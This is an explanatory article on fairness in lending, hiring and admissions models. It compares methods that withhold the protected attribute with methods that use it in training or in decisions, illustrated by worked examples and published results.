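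Reich proves that the lower group can match the higher group's true positive rate only if it makes up a larger share of approvals than of repayers, or if its predictions are more accurate. Neither holds in the uneven split, where group 1 supplies 40% of the repayers but receives 20% of the approvals, and the score is equally accurate for both groups. Deleting features can make things worse by adding uncertainty. Reich suggests collecting more data about the lower group instead, which requires the lender to know who belongs to it.

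The lender applied the same cut-off to everyone, so these gaps don't mean that it held one group to a harsher standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes a lender that approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Among borrowers, 71% of one group and 64% of the other repay, because the first group has more people well above the threshold. Someone who thinks fairness requires only a uniform standard could accept such differences, but would then have to give up equalized odds as a test.

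The tendency can reverse if the score is sufficiently more informative about the lower group. It can also arise in other ways. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), removing race, ethnicity and gender from a hiring algorithm's inputs made it select many more Asian applicants relative to white ones, and Asian applicants had relatively high hire rates in the data. But this algorithm gave a bonus to unusual candidates, and Asian applicants' backgrounds looked more unusual when their shared ethnicity was no longer an input.

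### Can outside knowledge do better than chance?

The identical-data argument applies to an algorithm that has only the information in the file. A human designer may know much more, for instance that postcode is closely related to race, and can build this knowledge into the training.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*. In their method, a person with domain knowledge names features related to the protected attribute, and the algorithm penalises correlation between those features and the predictions. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which contains US criminal records for predicting reoffending, with race as the protected attribute. The parity gap is the difference in average predictions between racial groups.

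| Training method on COMPAS | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.171 | 68.1% |
| Penalty on features chosen with domain knowledge | 0.143 | 66.1% |
| Penalty on randomly chosen features | 0.161 | 63.7% |
| Chosen features deleted | 0.185 | 59.5% |
| Penalty on race itself | 0.122 | 67.4% |

Using domain knowledge gave a little over half the improvement that using race itself did. This result is only suggestive, because each method was run just five times and the standard deviations were around 0.02. On an income dataset with gender as the protected attribute, random features reduced the parity gap slightly more than the chosen features did, but the chosen features were better at equalising true positive rates.

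The method also needs strong proxies. Suppose the penalty removes all correlation between the predictions and a feature whose correlation with race is r. A theorem by Zhao and colleagues implies that the predictions could still have a correlation with race of up to √(1 − r²), which is 0.44 even for r = 0.9.

For COMPAS, Zhao and colleagues drew the designer's knowledge from earlier findings of racial bias in the risk scores and from government reports about race and gender. Both sources required someone to record race, so this knowledge replaces the missing column with a summary of race data that others collected.

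How well summary statistics can replace individual protected attributes depends on the fairness criterion. Suppose a survey tells the bank that high and low scorers are evenly divided between two equal groups. Because the score alone determines approval, the bank can conclude that its approval rates are equal. But it can't check equalized odds. All 25 high scorers in group 0 could repay and none of its low scorers. Then 15 high scorers and 20 low scorers in group 1 must repay to match the bank's totals. The rule would approve 100% of repayers in group 0 and 43% in group 1, but the reverse would be equally consistent with the survey.

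Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that this kind of ambiguity generally remains even with unlimited data. The ambiguity disappears if we assume that group membership makes no difference to decisions or outcomes among people with the same proxies. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption too unrealistic in many settings, and it rules out in advance much of what an auditor would want to investigate.

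A designer can also try changing what the model predicts. This reduced a racial disparity in a model for selecting tax audits, but confirming the improvement requires information about race. That information also has to describe the people who apply. In an example from Lechner and colleagues, a training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. A census could show who lives near the branch, but not which of them will ask for a loan.

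## What can be guaranteed without the attribute?

No rule whose decisions depend on the features can satisfy demographic parity under every possible grouping. But a developer can guarantee other properties without knowing anyone's group, and some of these guarantees cover groups nobody has thought to define.

The simplest guarantee is that any two people with the same recorded features will be treated identically, which is called the twin test. A blind model always passes this test, but a lender with a separate threshold for each group can't guarantee that it will. The test covers only recorded features, however, and Reich's example showed that people with the same true ability to repay can have very different chances of approval if their groups' finances look different on paper. The similarity rule of Dwork and colleagues extends the guarantee to similar people, but Wang and colleagues warn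 that enforcing such consistency on everyone may restrict the predictions for some groups more than for others.

### Training for the worst-off share

A stronger guarantee concerns accuracy. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) start from speech recognisers that work well on average but badly for people with minority accents. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where a person's loss measures how wrong the model is about them. A small group contributes little to that average. Its members may also stop using the product, which leaves even less of their data for the next round of training.

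Distributionally robust training can limit a group's average loss without using the protected attribute. In its simplest form, the developer picks a share α, say 25%, and trains the model to minimise the average loss of the 25% of people with the highest losses. The developer doesn't need to know in advance who these people are, because they can be found from their losses during training. Any group that makes up at least 25% of the population then has an average loss no higher than theirs, because they are the people for whom the model does worst.

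Suppose 90 people are at −1 on a line and 10 are at 1, and the model must pick one point for everybody, with distance as the loss. Ordinary training picks −1, which gives the majority a loss of 0 and the minority a loss of 2. Training to minimize the loss of the worst-off 10% picks 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1 but raises the average loss from 0.2 to 1. Hashimoto and colleagues use a similar example and defend this kind of tradeoff by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

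The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose a lender makes 20 wrong decisions about 100 people, and each error counts as a loss of 1. With α = 25%, the worst-off 25 people include all 20 errors, so the bound guarantees only that no group of that size has an error rate above 80%. If the errors are spread evenly, every group has a rate of 20%. But a group of 25 could contain all 20 errors while the other 75 people have none. The same bound therefore allows a gap between the groups of anywhere from 0 to 80 percentage points.

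Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version of the method, which considers every reweighting of the data within a distance of (1/α − 1)² of the original. In practice, the algorithm ignores people whose loss is below a threshold η and minimises the average of

(loss − η)²

over the rest, counting the ignored people as zero. Because this version allows more extreme reweightings, its bound is looser still. In the lending example it comes to 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

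Counting errors also removes the method's advantage over ordinary training. With 25 errors or fewer, the simple bound is the number of errors divided by 25, so the model with the lowest bound is the one with the fewest errors. The method needs graded losses, such as the distance in the example above, that distinguish people the model serves badly from those it serves very badly. It works best when everyone within a group has a similar loss.

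The main human test used a text autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets using versions of the system, then rate it and say whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. Robust training raised minority users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and their retention from 70% to 85%, but slightly lowered both for users of Standard American English.

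Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless call their approach unsuitable for loans, criminality or admissions. The people with the highest losses in such data may not belong to groups that have historically faced discrimination. Some may have wrong labels. The algorithm cannot distinguish a borrower whom the bank mistakenly recorded as a defaulter from someone whom the model serves badly.

### Looking for regions of error

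Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to deal with this weakness. Their method doesn't chase individual high losses. It looks for regions of the data where errors cluster, on the assumption that a badly served group will usually share some recorded characteristics. Training involves two models, a learner that makes the predictions and an adversary that decides how much each person counts:

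1. The learner makes predictions from the features, which exclude the protected attribute.
2. The adversary takes each person's features and true label and produces a score f between 0 and 1. Its training pushes f up where the learner's loss is high.
3. Each person receives the weight 1 + f / (average f). The 1 ensures that nobody drops out of training altogether.
4. The learner adjusts its predictions to reduce the weighted loss, and the cycle repeats.

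A person whose score is three times the average therefore has a weight of 4. Lahoti and colleagues found that a very simple adversary, which only adds up weighted features, worked best on their datasets. This adversary can't single out scattered individuals, so an isolated wrong label has less influence.

They removed race and sex from the data for training and tuning, then used them afterwards to score the results for each group. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the AUC for the worst-off group, averaged over ten runs. Only the last two methods were trained with the protected attributes.

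| Method | Income | Law school | Reoffending (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Distributionally robust training, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Reweighting by group and label | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
| Penalty on the gap between groups | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.645 |

On the first two datasets, the blind method beat ordinary training and at least one method that used the attributes. The gain was much larger, from 0.875 to 0.942, for the smallest group in the income data. On COMPAS, the worst-off group did slightly worse than under ordinary training.

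These results challenge the view that a developer can do nothing for a group without its labels. But they aren't evidence about parity, because AUC measures only the ranking within each group. If a lender subtracted 0.2 from the score of everyone in one group, no group's AUC would change, but far fewer members of that group would clear the cut-off. The gap penalty was designed for parity. It did poorly on the income data as measured by AUC, but it reduced the gap in false positive rates between the sexes to between 0.02 and 0.05.

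Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the features and labels to contain some information about the groups, and that it offers no assurance of improvement if they contain none. They tested for this information by training a simple model to predict race from the other data. It was right for 90% of people in the income data and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in COMPAS, where the method had failed to help the worst-off group. The first two figures may overstate how much information the features contain, because a model can score high accuracy by guessing the majority group when most people belong to it. The method therefore depends on the same proxies that make a blind model discriminate.

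The other limit is noisy labels. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped some of the income labels at random, performance for women fell under both blind methods. It fell much more steeply under distributionally robust training once the share of wrong labels passed 20%, the minimum group size they had set for that method. COMPAS labels are known to be noisy, which may be another reason for the poor results there.

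### Calibration for every group the features can describe

Liu and colleagues showed that accurate models tend to be roughly calibrated by group, but they also proved that in the worst case ordinary training can't do much better than their bound. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) propose enforcing calibration directly for far more groups than anyone could list by hand. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, on every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and the collection might contain every group that a combination of four features can pick out, such as renters under 30 who have a car loan and changed jobs last year.

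The algorithm repeatedly finds a mistake and corrects it. Suppose a lender's model gives 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of repaying, and 600 of them repay. The score is right on average for the whole group, but the algorithm searches the collection and finds that 200 of these applicants are renters with new jobs, of whom 75% repay. It raises their scores to 75%. The other 800 now have a repayment rate of 56.25%, so if the tolerance is tighter than 3.75 points, a later step lowers their scores. The process stops when no group in the collection has a score off by more than the tolerance.

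Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this takes a limited number of steps. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises quickly as the groups get smaller or the tolerance gets tighter. The running time generally grows in proportion to the number of groups, so the search can be slow. The corrections hardly reduce accuracy, because each one moves the scores closer to the real outcome rates.

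A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average score, which would be perfectly calibrated for the group but too low for its most reliable members. Calibration on a few broad groups allows this, but multicalibration rules it out if the features can identify those members.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of multicalibration that Meta runs on hundreds of models. The developer lists the features to protect, and the algorithm finds the miscalibrated regions by fitting small decision trees to those features and the current predictions. In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method on 24. Across more than 120 models, it improved the overall log loss, a measure of prediction error, for 88.7%. These results show that multicalibration is practical at scale and usually helps prediction, but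 they don't show how any legally protected group fared. A developer who wants to protect age groups this way also still needs people's ages.

If the data lack race, the guarantee covers the residents of a postcode but not the Black residents of that postcode. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records and 60 of them repay, so that a score of 60% is right for every group that the features can describe. Of the 80 Black applicants, 52 (65%) repay, while 8 of the other 20 (40%) do. The score is too low for the Black applicants and too high for the others, but neither error can be detected from the data. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) states that no method can guarantee multicalibration for the true groups without data on who belongs to them. The paper's method can limit the size of the violation, but only if someone supplies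 a way of guessing each person's group and knows how often the guess is wrong.

Calibration and equalized odds still conflict under multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecast that gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast is calibrated in both cities, but the mayor of the first could complain that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's. The researchers consider this complaint unreasonable, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. They accept that equalized odds may still be appropriate as a deliberate correction for past discrimination, which multicalibration doesn't attempt.

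### How blind methods compare with methods that use the attribute

The demographic-agnostic algorithm from the first section, which sorts people into groups of its own making and trains a classifier for each, comes with a theorem about what it loses by not knowing the real groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* measures how strongly each group prefers its own classifier, and proves that the shortfall compared with using the protected attribute is at most

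3 × the largest discrepancy between a learned group and the corresponding real group.

The discrepancy is zero if the features determine each person's group exactly and the algorithm finds those groups. Otherwise the bound allows some loss, and a developer without the attribute can't calculate how much.

In the experiments, the learned groups beat a split by the protected attribute on four of five datasets. On German credit data, for example, 90.6% of people had a classifier at least as good for them as any alternative, compared with 78.9% when the split was by sex. These results show that race or sex is often a poor way to divide people if the aim is accurate prediction. But the experiments evaluated each method on the groups it had formed, so they don't show how women or Black defendants fared under the learned groups.

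Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) ran a more direct comparison in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*. They trained 14 classifiers on four datasets, covering public health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission, and measured how far each was from equalized odds between men and women. Two were the blind methods described above. On three of the four datasets, adversarial reweighting did nearly as well as the methods that used sex. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that demographic data are not always necessary to achieve fairness.

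That is the best direct evidence against Žliobaitė's claim, but it is weaker than it looks. On the law school and readmission data, where the blind methods did best, ordinary classifiers with no fairness constraint also came close to equalized odds, so there was little unfairness to correct. The blind methods' results varied a lot from run to run on the insurance data, and they did not achieve equalized odds on the employment data.

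Ghosh and colleagues also randomly flipped a share of the sex labels before training. When each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the column contains no information about anyone's sex, yet most of the fairness-aware methods still scored close to equalized odds. Their scores on this test are therefore little evidence of how much real sex labels help.

The score can also understate unfairness, because it averages the signed differences in true positive rates and false positive rates, which can cancel out. Suppose a lender's approval rate was 20 points lower for women than for men among applicants who would repay, and 20 points higher among those who would default. The lender would get a perfect score of zero.

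Having the attribute did not guarantee a fair classifier either, since a developer can still choose a bad method. The two least fair classifiers in the main comparison both used sex in training and again when making decisions.

Wang and colleagues report in their survey that, in some studies but not others, improving the worst-off group's accuracy also narrowed gaps such as those in equalized odds. They also note that in classification, the "worst-off group" an algorithm finds may consist mostly of the people it happened to misclassify, who need not resemble any real community.

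### Why protecting accuracy does not secure parity

A cap on every group's error rate limits the gap in error rates between groups. If no large group has an error rate above 5%, the rates of any two such groups differ by at most 5 points. For a speech recogniser, that may be all the fairness anyone wants, and a developer can pursue it without asking users about their race.

Lending is different because the kind of error matters. If a group has 100 applicants, of whom 10 would repay, and the bank refuses all 100, its error rate for the group is only 10%, but it has refused everyone who would have repaid. Demographic parity is harder still to guarantee, because even a model with no errors violates it when groups repay at different rates.

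Žliobaitė's claim is therefore too broad if it covers every kind of fairness. It holds for parity between particular groups, such as men and women, because a blind algorithm cannot measure whether a change to the model narrows or widens the gap between them. A blind method may still happen to produce a small gap, as adversarial reweighting did on some datasets. But Ghosh and colleagues could measure that gap only because the test data included everyone's sex, and they advise anyone who deploys such a method to keep collecting some demographic data, since the method's performance may worsen as circumstances change.

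To achieve parity, even a developer who has the attribute must also decide which groups to compare. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) proves that a fixed yes-or-no rule can't be free of bias with respect to a protected attribute within every possible subgroup, unless it gives practically everyone the same answer or the features carry no information about the attribute. A bank that equalises approval rates between men and women overall may still have a gap between them among applicants over 60, and it must decide in advance whether to control for that gap too.

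## Can the attribute be used in training and withheld from the finished model?

A developer who has the protected attribute can use it to change the data before fitting a model, to constrain the fitting, or to adjust a finished model's decisions. Žliobaitė wants developers to use it only in training, so that the finished model passes the twin test. Some critics agree with her that blind models don't ensure fairness, but argue that the attribute should also be available when the finished model is used to make decisions.

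### Before fitting: changing the data

One way to change the data is to alter how often each kind of person appears in it. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, work out how far to go. Suppose a fair classifier should approve people in group a whose chance of repaying is above a cut-off Hₐ. Their method multiplies the share of repayers from group a in the data by

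cₐ·(1 − Hₐ),

and the share of defaulters from group a by

cₐ·Hₐ,

where c₀ and c₁ are constants that make the new shares add up to 1.

If the cut-off for group 1 should be 40%, repayers in that group get a weight of 0.6 and defaulters a weight of 0.4. Among people in group 1 with a 40% chance of repaying, the weighted numbers of repayers and defaulters are equal (0.4 × 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.4), so their chance looks like 50%. An ordinary classifier trained on the weighted data, with the usual cut-off of 50%, therefore approves the right people. Nobody knows the right cut-offs in advance, so the algorithm tries different values, retrains the model each time, and narrows the range until the gap between groups is close to the chosen limit.

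Zeng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, no classifier is more accurate than theirs at the same level of disparity. Their proof covers a classifier that takes the group as an input, so the bank needs to know each applicant's group. A developer could leave out the group column when fitting to the resampled data. The model would then use the group only in training, but the proof would no longer cover it.

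Zeng and colleagues point out that a developer can transform the training features and labels until they are independent of group and still end up with an unfair model, because the features of real applicants have not been transformed.

### During fitting: adding a constraint

A developer can also limit the gap while fitting the model. Counting approvals directly makes this difficult, because a small change to the model has no effect on the count until somebody crosses the cut-off. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness constraints*, limit a smoother quantity instead. They minimise the usual training loss subject to

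| (1/n)·Σ (aᵢ − ā)·d(xᵢ) | ≤ c,

where aᵢ is person i's group (0 or 1), ā is the average of aᵢ, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the cut-off, which is positive for people the model approves and negative for people it refuses. The left side is the size of the covariance between group and distance, and c sets how much of it the developer will tolerate.

The group appears only in the constraint. The finished model calculates d from the features alone, so it doesn't need a new applicant's group.

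The covariance is only a proxy for the approval gap. With two groups, zero covariance means the groups have the same average signed distance from the cut-off. Suppose everyone in group 0 is at +1, while half of group 1 is at +4 and the other half at −2. Both averages are +1, so the constraint holds exactly, but the model approves all of group 0 and only half of group 1.

### After fitting: adjusting decisions by group

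In the group-aware method of Hardt and colleagues, a bank whose model only outputs "approve" or "refuse" chooses four probabilities,

P(final approval | model's decision, group),

one for each combination of decision and group. It picks the values that minimise its expected losses while satisfying equalized odds. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

In the earlier uneven split, the model approves all high scorers and refuses all low scorers, so it approves 89% of repayers in group 0 but only 33% in group 1. If a bad loan costs the bank twice as much as turning away a good borrower, the best solution is as follows.

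| | Chance of approval, group 0 | Chance of approval, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 58% | 100% |
| Low scorers | 0% | 28% |

The bank now approves 52% of repayers and 33% of defaulters in each group, so equalized odds holds. But the bank has to hold lotteries, and it must know every applicant's group. Two applicants with the same score also have very different chances of approval if they belong to different groups.

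### Why group thresholds are more accurate

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that if a developer wants equal approval rates, treating groups differently is the best way to get them. They call methods that use the attribute only in training "disparate learning processes".

Their main theorem compares two rules that approve the same share of group 0 as each other, and the same share of group 1. One rule sets a threshold for each group and approves a person with features x in group a if

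P(Y = 1 | x, a) ≥ tₐ.

According to one theorem, a rule with a separate decision threshold for each group is at least as accurate as the best rule that uses the protected attribute only in training. The two are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions.

The proof works by swapping decisions between people in the same group. Suppose a training-only rule approves someone with a 50% chance of repaying and refuses someone in the same group with a 70% chance. The expected number of correct decisions about these two people is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Swapping the decisions raises it to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and leaves the group's approval rate unchanged. Once no such swap is possible, the rule approves the people in each group who are most likely to repay, as a group threshold does.

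The uneven split illustrates the possible loss. Suppose the bank has money for 50 loans and wants the two groups of 50 to have equal approval rates. With a separate threshold for each group, it lends to 25 of the 40 high scorers in group 0, and to all 10 high scorers and 15 low scorers in group 1. If the group attribute is used only in training, the bank has only the score when it decides, and it can equalize approval rates only by holding a lottery among all the applicants.

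| Rule | Loans to group 0 | Loans to group 1 | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blind model | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Group thresholds | 25 | 25 | 34 |
| Training-only | 25 | 25 | 30 |

The theorem assumes that the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that with unbalanced or unrepresentative data, it may be hard to estimate these chances well enough to realise the advantage. They add that their results don't directly cover equality of opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Zeng and colleagues later proved that group thresholds are optimal for both that criterion and equalized odds.

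### How a model can reconstruct the attribute

The training-only rule did badly in this example because the score predicted group poorly. Suppose the bank also had each applicant's postcode, and the two groups had no postcodes in common. A training-only rule could then favour low scorers from group 1's postcodes, and borrowers would repay 34 of its 50 loans, the same as with group thresholds.

More generally, if some calculation g recovers the group from the features, so that a = g(x), then any group-aware rule f(x, a) can take the form

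f(x, g(x)),

which uses only the features. The new rule passes the twin test on paper because the attribute isn't an input, but it makes the same decisions as the old one. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect. A training-only method that seeks the most accurate rule with equal approval rates will arrive at this one if the model is flexible enough, since no other rule does better.

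Features rarely reveal a person's group perfectly, but the more they reveal, the better a method that uses the attribute only in training can perform. Lipton and colleagues add that this gives developers a reason to include features that predict group but have nothing to do with the outcome.

### Long hair and work experience

When the features only partly reveal a person's group, a model that uses group membership only in training can reward people for resembling a group they don't belong to. Lipton and colleagues showed this with 2,000 simulated job applicants, half of them women. The women had longer hair than the men and an average of 5 years' work experience, compared with 11 for the men. Past hiring depended only on experience, and an applicant with about 10 years had a 50% chance of being hired.

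Lipton and colleagues applied the method of Zafar and colleagues to these data. The method gave weight to hair length, which nearly equalised the hiring rates, with women hired at 105% of the men's rate. Several women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old process would have hired, were rejected because they had short hair. Long hair got jobs for several men who had too little experience to be hired before. Group thresholds would have selected the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

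Lipton and colleagues concede that no sensible employer would use hair length in a hiring algorithm. But removing it would leave only experience, and any rule that prefers more experienced candidates would then hire men at a higher rate unless it hired everyone or no one. The criticism applies to training-only methods that aim for equal rates. Žliobaitė's remedy, which fits the model with the attribute and then averages it out, would give hair length no weight here but would leave the gap in hiring rates.

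### Graduate admissions

The second experiment used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university over 11 years. Faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above the bar or not, and men and women had passed at almost the same rate. To create a bias to correct, Lipton and colleagues relabelled a quarter of the successful women as "reject". (The formula in their paper would relabel three quarters, but a quarter fits the results better.) They held back half of the records for testing.

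The other features, such as country of origin and research interests, predicted gender only weakly. A model trained to predict gender from them had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The table shows the selection ratio, which is the women's admission rate as a percentage of the men's.

| Method | Selection ratio |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.4% |
| Training-only (Zafar and colleagues) | 77.6% |
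| Group thresholds, same accuracy as training-only | 78.3% |
| Group thresholds, accuracy less than 1% lower | about 100% |

At equal accuracy, the two methods differ by less than a percentage point, which is weak evidence against training-only use. They differ more in the highest parity they can reach. The training-only method could not exceed 77.6% at any setting, while group thresholds could reach full parity with little loss of accuracy.

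The training-only method was meant to help women, but it also changed the decision for 43 applicants from "admit" to "reject", including 5 women whose other features looked more like a typical man's. With group thresholds, the developer can prevent this by never rejecting a woman whom the ordinary model would have admitted.

### Five public datasets

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The protected attribute is gender in the income and credit data, and marital status in the other three. The selection ratio here compares how often the model predicts the outcome for each group. The last column shows what group thresholds achieve at the same accuracy as the training-only method.

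| Predicted outcome | Ordinary training: ratio (accuracy) | Training-only: ratio (accuracy) | Group thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 31% (0.85) | 29% (0.85) | 52.9% |
| Customer subscribes | 82% (0.89) | 102% (0.89) | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | 88% (0.82) | 85% (0.74) | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves | 65% (0.87) | 69% (0.86) | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | 49% (0.80) | 84% (0.79) | 100.2% |

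Group thresholds reached near-parity on four datasets and did far better than the training-only method on the income data. The training-only method made the ratio slightly worse on two datasets. But it reached parity on the subscription data without losing accuracy, and on the customer departure data it closed most of the gap and lost one percentage point of accuracy.

The credit result is a poor test of training-only methods in general. Between 21% and 24% of each group defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be right at least 76% of the time. The training-only method was right only 74% of the time, which suggests something went wrong in the fitting. Lipton and colleagues note that the method relies on an approximation and doesn't guarantee accuracy. They also say they weren't trying to beat any particular method, and that the theorem limits all training-only methods.

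### What group thresholds give up

Group thresholds fail the twin test by design. In the lottery example above, a low scorer in group 1 had a 28% chance of a loan, while a low scorer in group 0 had none. Such treatment may well be unlawful, whether or not it is right in principle. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment decisions that discriminate on the basis of certain protected characteristics. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) cites the US Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions as a reason to study models that use the attribute only in training.

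Lipton and colleagues accept that the legality of group thresholds is debatable and note that training-only methods fit well with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because of the race of the people who passed, but it allowed employers to consider fairness to every group when designing a test. Training a model with the attribute resembles designing a test. If the law forbids group thresholds, a developer has to choose between a training-only model and a blind one, even though group thresholds are more accurate.

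The theorem also assumes that the labels are correct. It measures accuracy by agreement with past outcomes, which in hiring or admissions may reflect prejudice. In the admissions experiment, admitting a woman whose label the researchers had changed would count as an error, even though the faculty had judged her to be above the bar. Part of the apparent loss of accuracy from parity in such data comes from disagreeing with biased decisions.

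Biased labels don't always undermine group thresholds. Lipton and colleagues changed the women's labels at random, which lowers every woman's chance of a positive label by the same proportion. A chance of 80% becomes 60% and one of 60% becomes 45%, so the ranking among women stays the same and group thresholds still select the strongest women. The problem arises when bias affects some women more than others. If past recruiters had marked down only mothers, the model would rank mothers below equally able women without children, and equal hiring rates for men and women would not correct this.

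### The best possible training-only rule

A defender of training-only use might hope that a better method would spare the short-haired women. Later mathematical work shows that this is impossible if the aim is the most accurate rule with equal approval rates. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, and Zeng and colleagues derived the form of this rule. For two groups that make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, it approves a person with features x if

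P(Y = 1 | x) > 1/2 + (t/2)·[P(A = 1 | x)/p₁ − P(A = 0 | x)/p₀],

where t is a single number, chosen to close the gap. The expression in square brackets measures how strongly the features point to one group or the other. The rule therefore has a sliding threshold that depends on an estimate of each person's group.

Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, women are group 1, and closing the gap requires t = −0.1.

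| Probability that the applicant is a woman, given the features | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 75% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 0% | 60% |

A woman whose features suggest a 25% probability of being a woman faces a higher cut-off than a man whose features suggest a 75% probability of being a woman. What happened to the short-haired women therefore happens even under the best training-only rule, not just under one method. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several protected attributes at once, where the correction becomes a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each group.

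A similar result holds for predictions on a continuous scale, such as salaries. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* proves that the best prediction under demographic parity depends only on the ordinary prediction and a measure of how strongly the features indicate one group. It also proves that if the ordinary predictions violate parity and the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty, satisfying demographic parity without the attribute must change the ranking within at least one group.

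To see why, take someone whose features could belong to either group and whose predicted salary is at the 30th percentile of group 0 and the 70th percentile of group 1. Demographic parity requires the new predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. If nobody's rank within their group changed, this person's new prediction would have to be at both the 30th and the 70th percentile of that distribution. A group-aware model can avoid the contradiction by giving two different predictions, one for each group, but a training-only model has to give one. (Ties count as disturbing the ranking, so predicting the same salary for everyone is no escape.)

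In some populations, the best training-only rules reject a candidate when there are more places but accept the same candidate when there are fewer. This can happen because the correction for group changes with the cut-off, so a candidate whose features point to the favoured group may gain more from the correction than they lose from the tougher standard. When it does, no single set of scores gives the best fair decisions at every cut-off.

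### How much accuracy does withholding the attribute cost?

Hou and Zhang trace the extra cost of withholding the attribute to errors in predicting it. Suppose there are 50 people in each group and the bank wants to raise group 1's approval rate relative to group 0's. Approving one more person known to be in group 1 closes the gap by 2 percentage points. If the features suggest only a 60% chance that the person is in group 1, the expected effect is

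0.6/50 − 0.4/50 = 0.4 points.

The bank has to change five times as many decisions for the same effect, and each change makes the approvals less accurate. This may help explain why the training-only method got stuck in the admissions experiment, where the features were such poor predictors of gender. Hou and Zhang warn that under a very strict fairness limit, a training-only classifier may become too inaccurate to be useful.

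Hou and Zhang's method adjusts any existing classifier so that, with a probability the developer chooses, the fairness gap stays within a chosen limit whatever the sample size or the distribution of the data. Most earlier methods guarantee this only as the amount of data grows without bound. One version of the method needs only the features of new applicants, so adjusting a model after fitting doesn't always require knowing their group.

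A developer who finds full parity too costly can aim for part of it. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, find the predictions f(x) that minimise

average of (f(x) − η(x))² + λ × unfairness,

where η(x) is the best ordinary prediction and λ sets how much weight fairness gets. Their method pairs people whose features point to one group with people whose features point to the other, and moves the two predictions closer together. The person whose features point more strongly to a group moves further.

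Suppose the ordinary model predicts grade averages of 3.0 for one student and 2.6 for another, and the first student's features point to a group three times as strongly as the second's (1.5 against 0.5 on the paper's scale). With λ = 1, the predictions become 2.8 and 2.67. As λ grows, both approach 2.7. This version measures unfairness by the squared distance between predictions, so every prediction shifts a little. An alternative measure counts only how many people receive predictions that the other group doesn't get. With that measure, the model merges the pairs of predictions that can be merged with little added error and leaves the others unchanged.

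Generali Lince and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. For 20,649 US law students, they predicted first-year grades, with white and non-white students as the groups. For 1,994 US communities, they predicted violent crime rates, with the groups defined by majority race. On both datasets, the training-only version with the squared-distance measure achieved nearly as good a trade-off as a model that also has the attribute when making decisions. Withholding the attribute from the finished model can therefore have little effect on the trade-off. However, the community data include many demographic features, which may make the group easy to predict.

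A simpler approach, which predicts each person's group and applies that group's correction, did worse, leaving the gap between the groups largely in place on simulated data. Gaucher and colleagues had already pointed out that this approach doesn't satisfy demographic parity in general, because it applies the wrong correction to anyone whose group it predicts wrongly. The better methods use the probability that a person belongs to each group instead of a single prediction.

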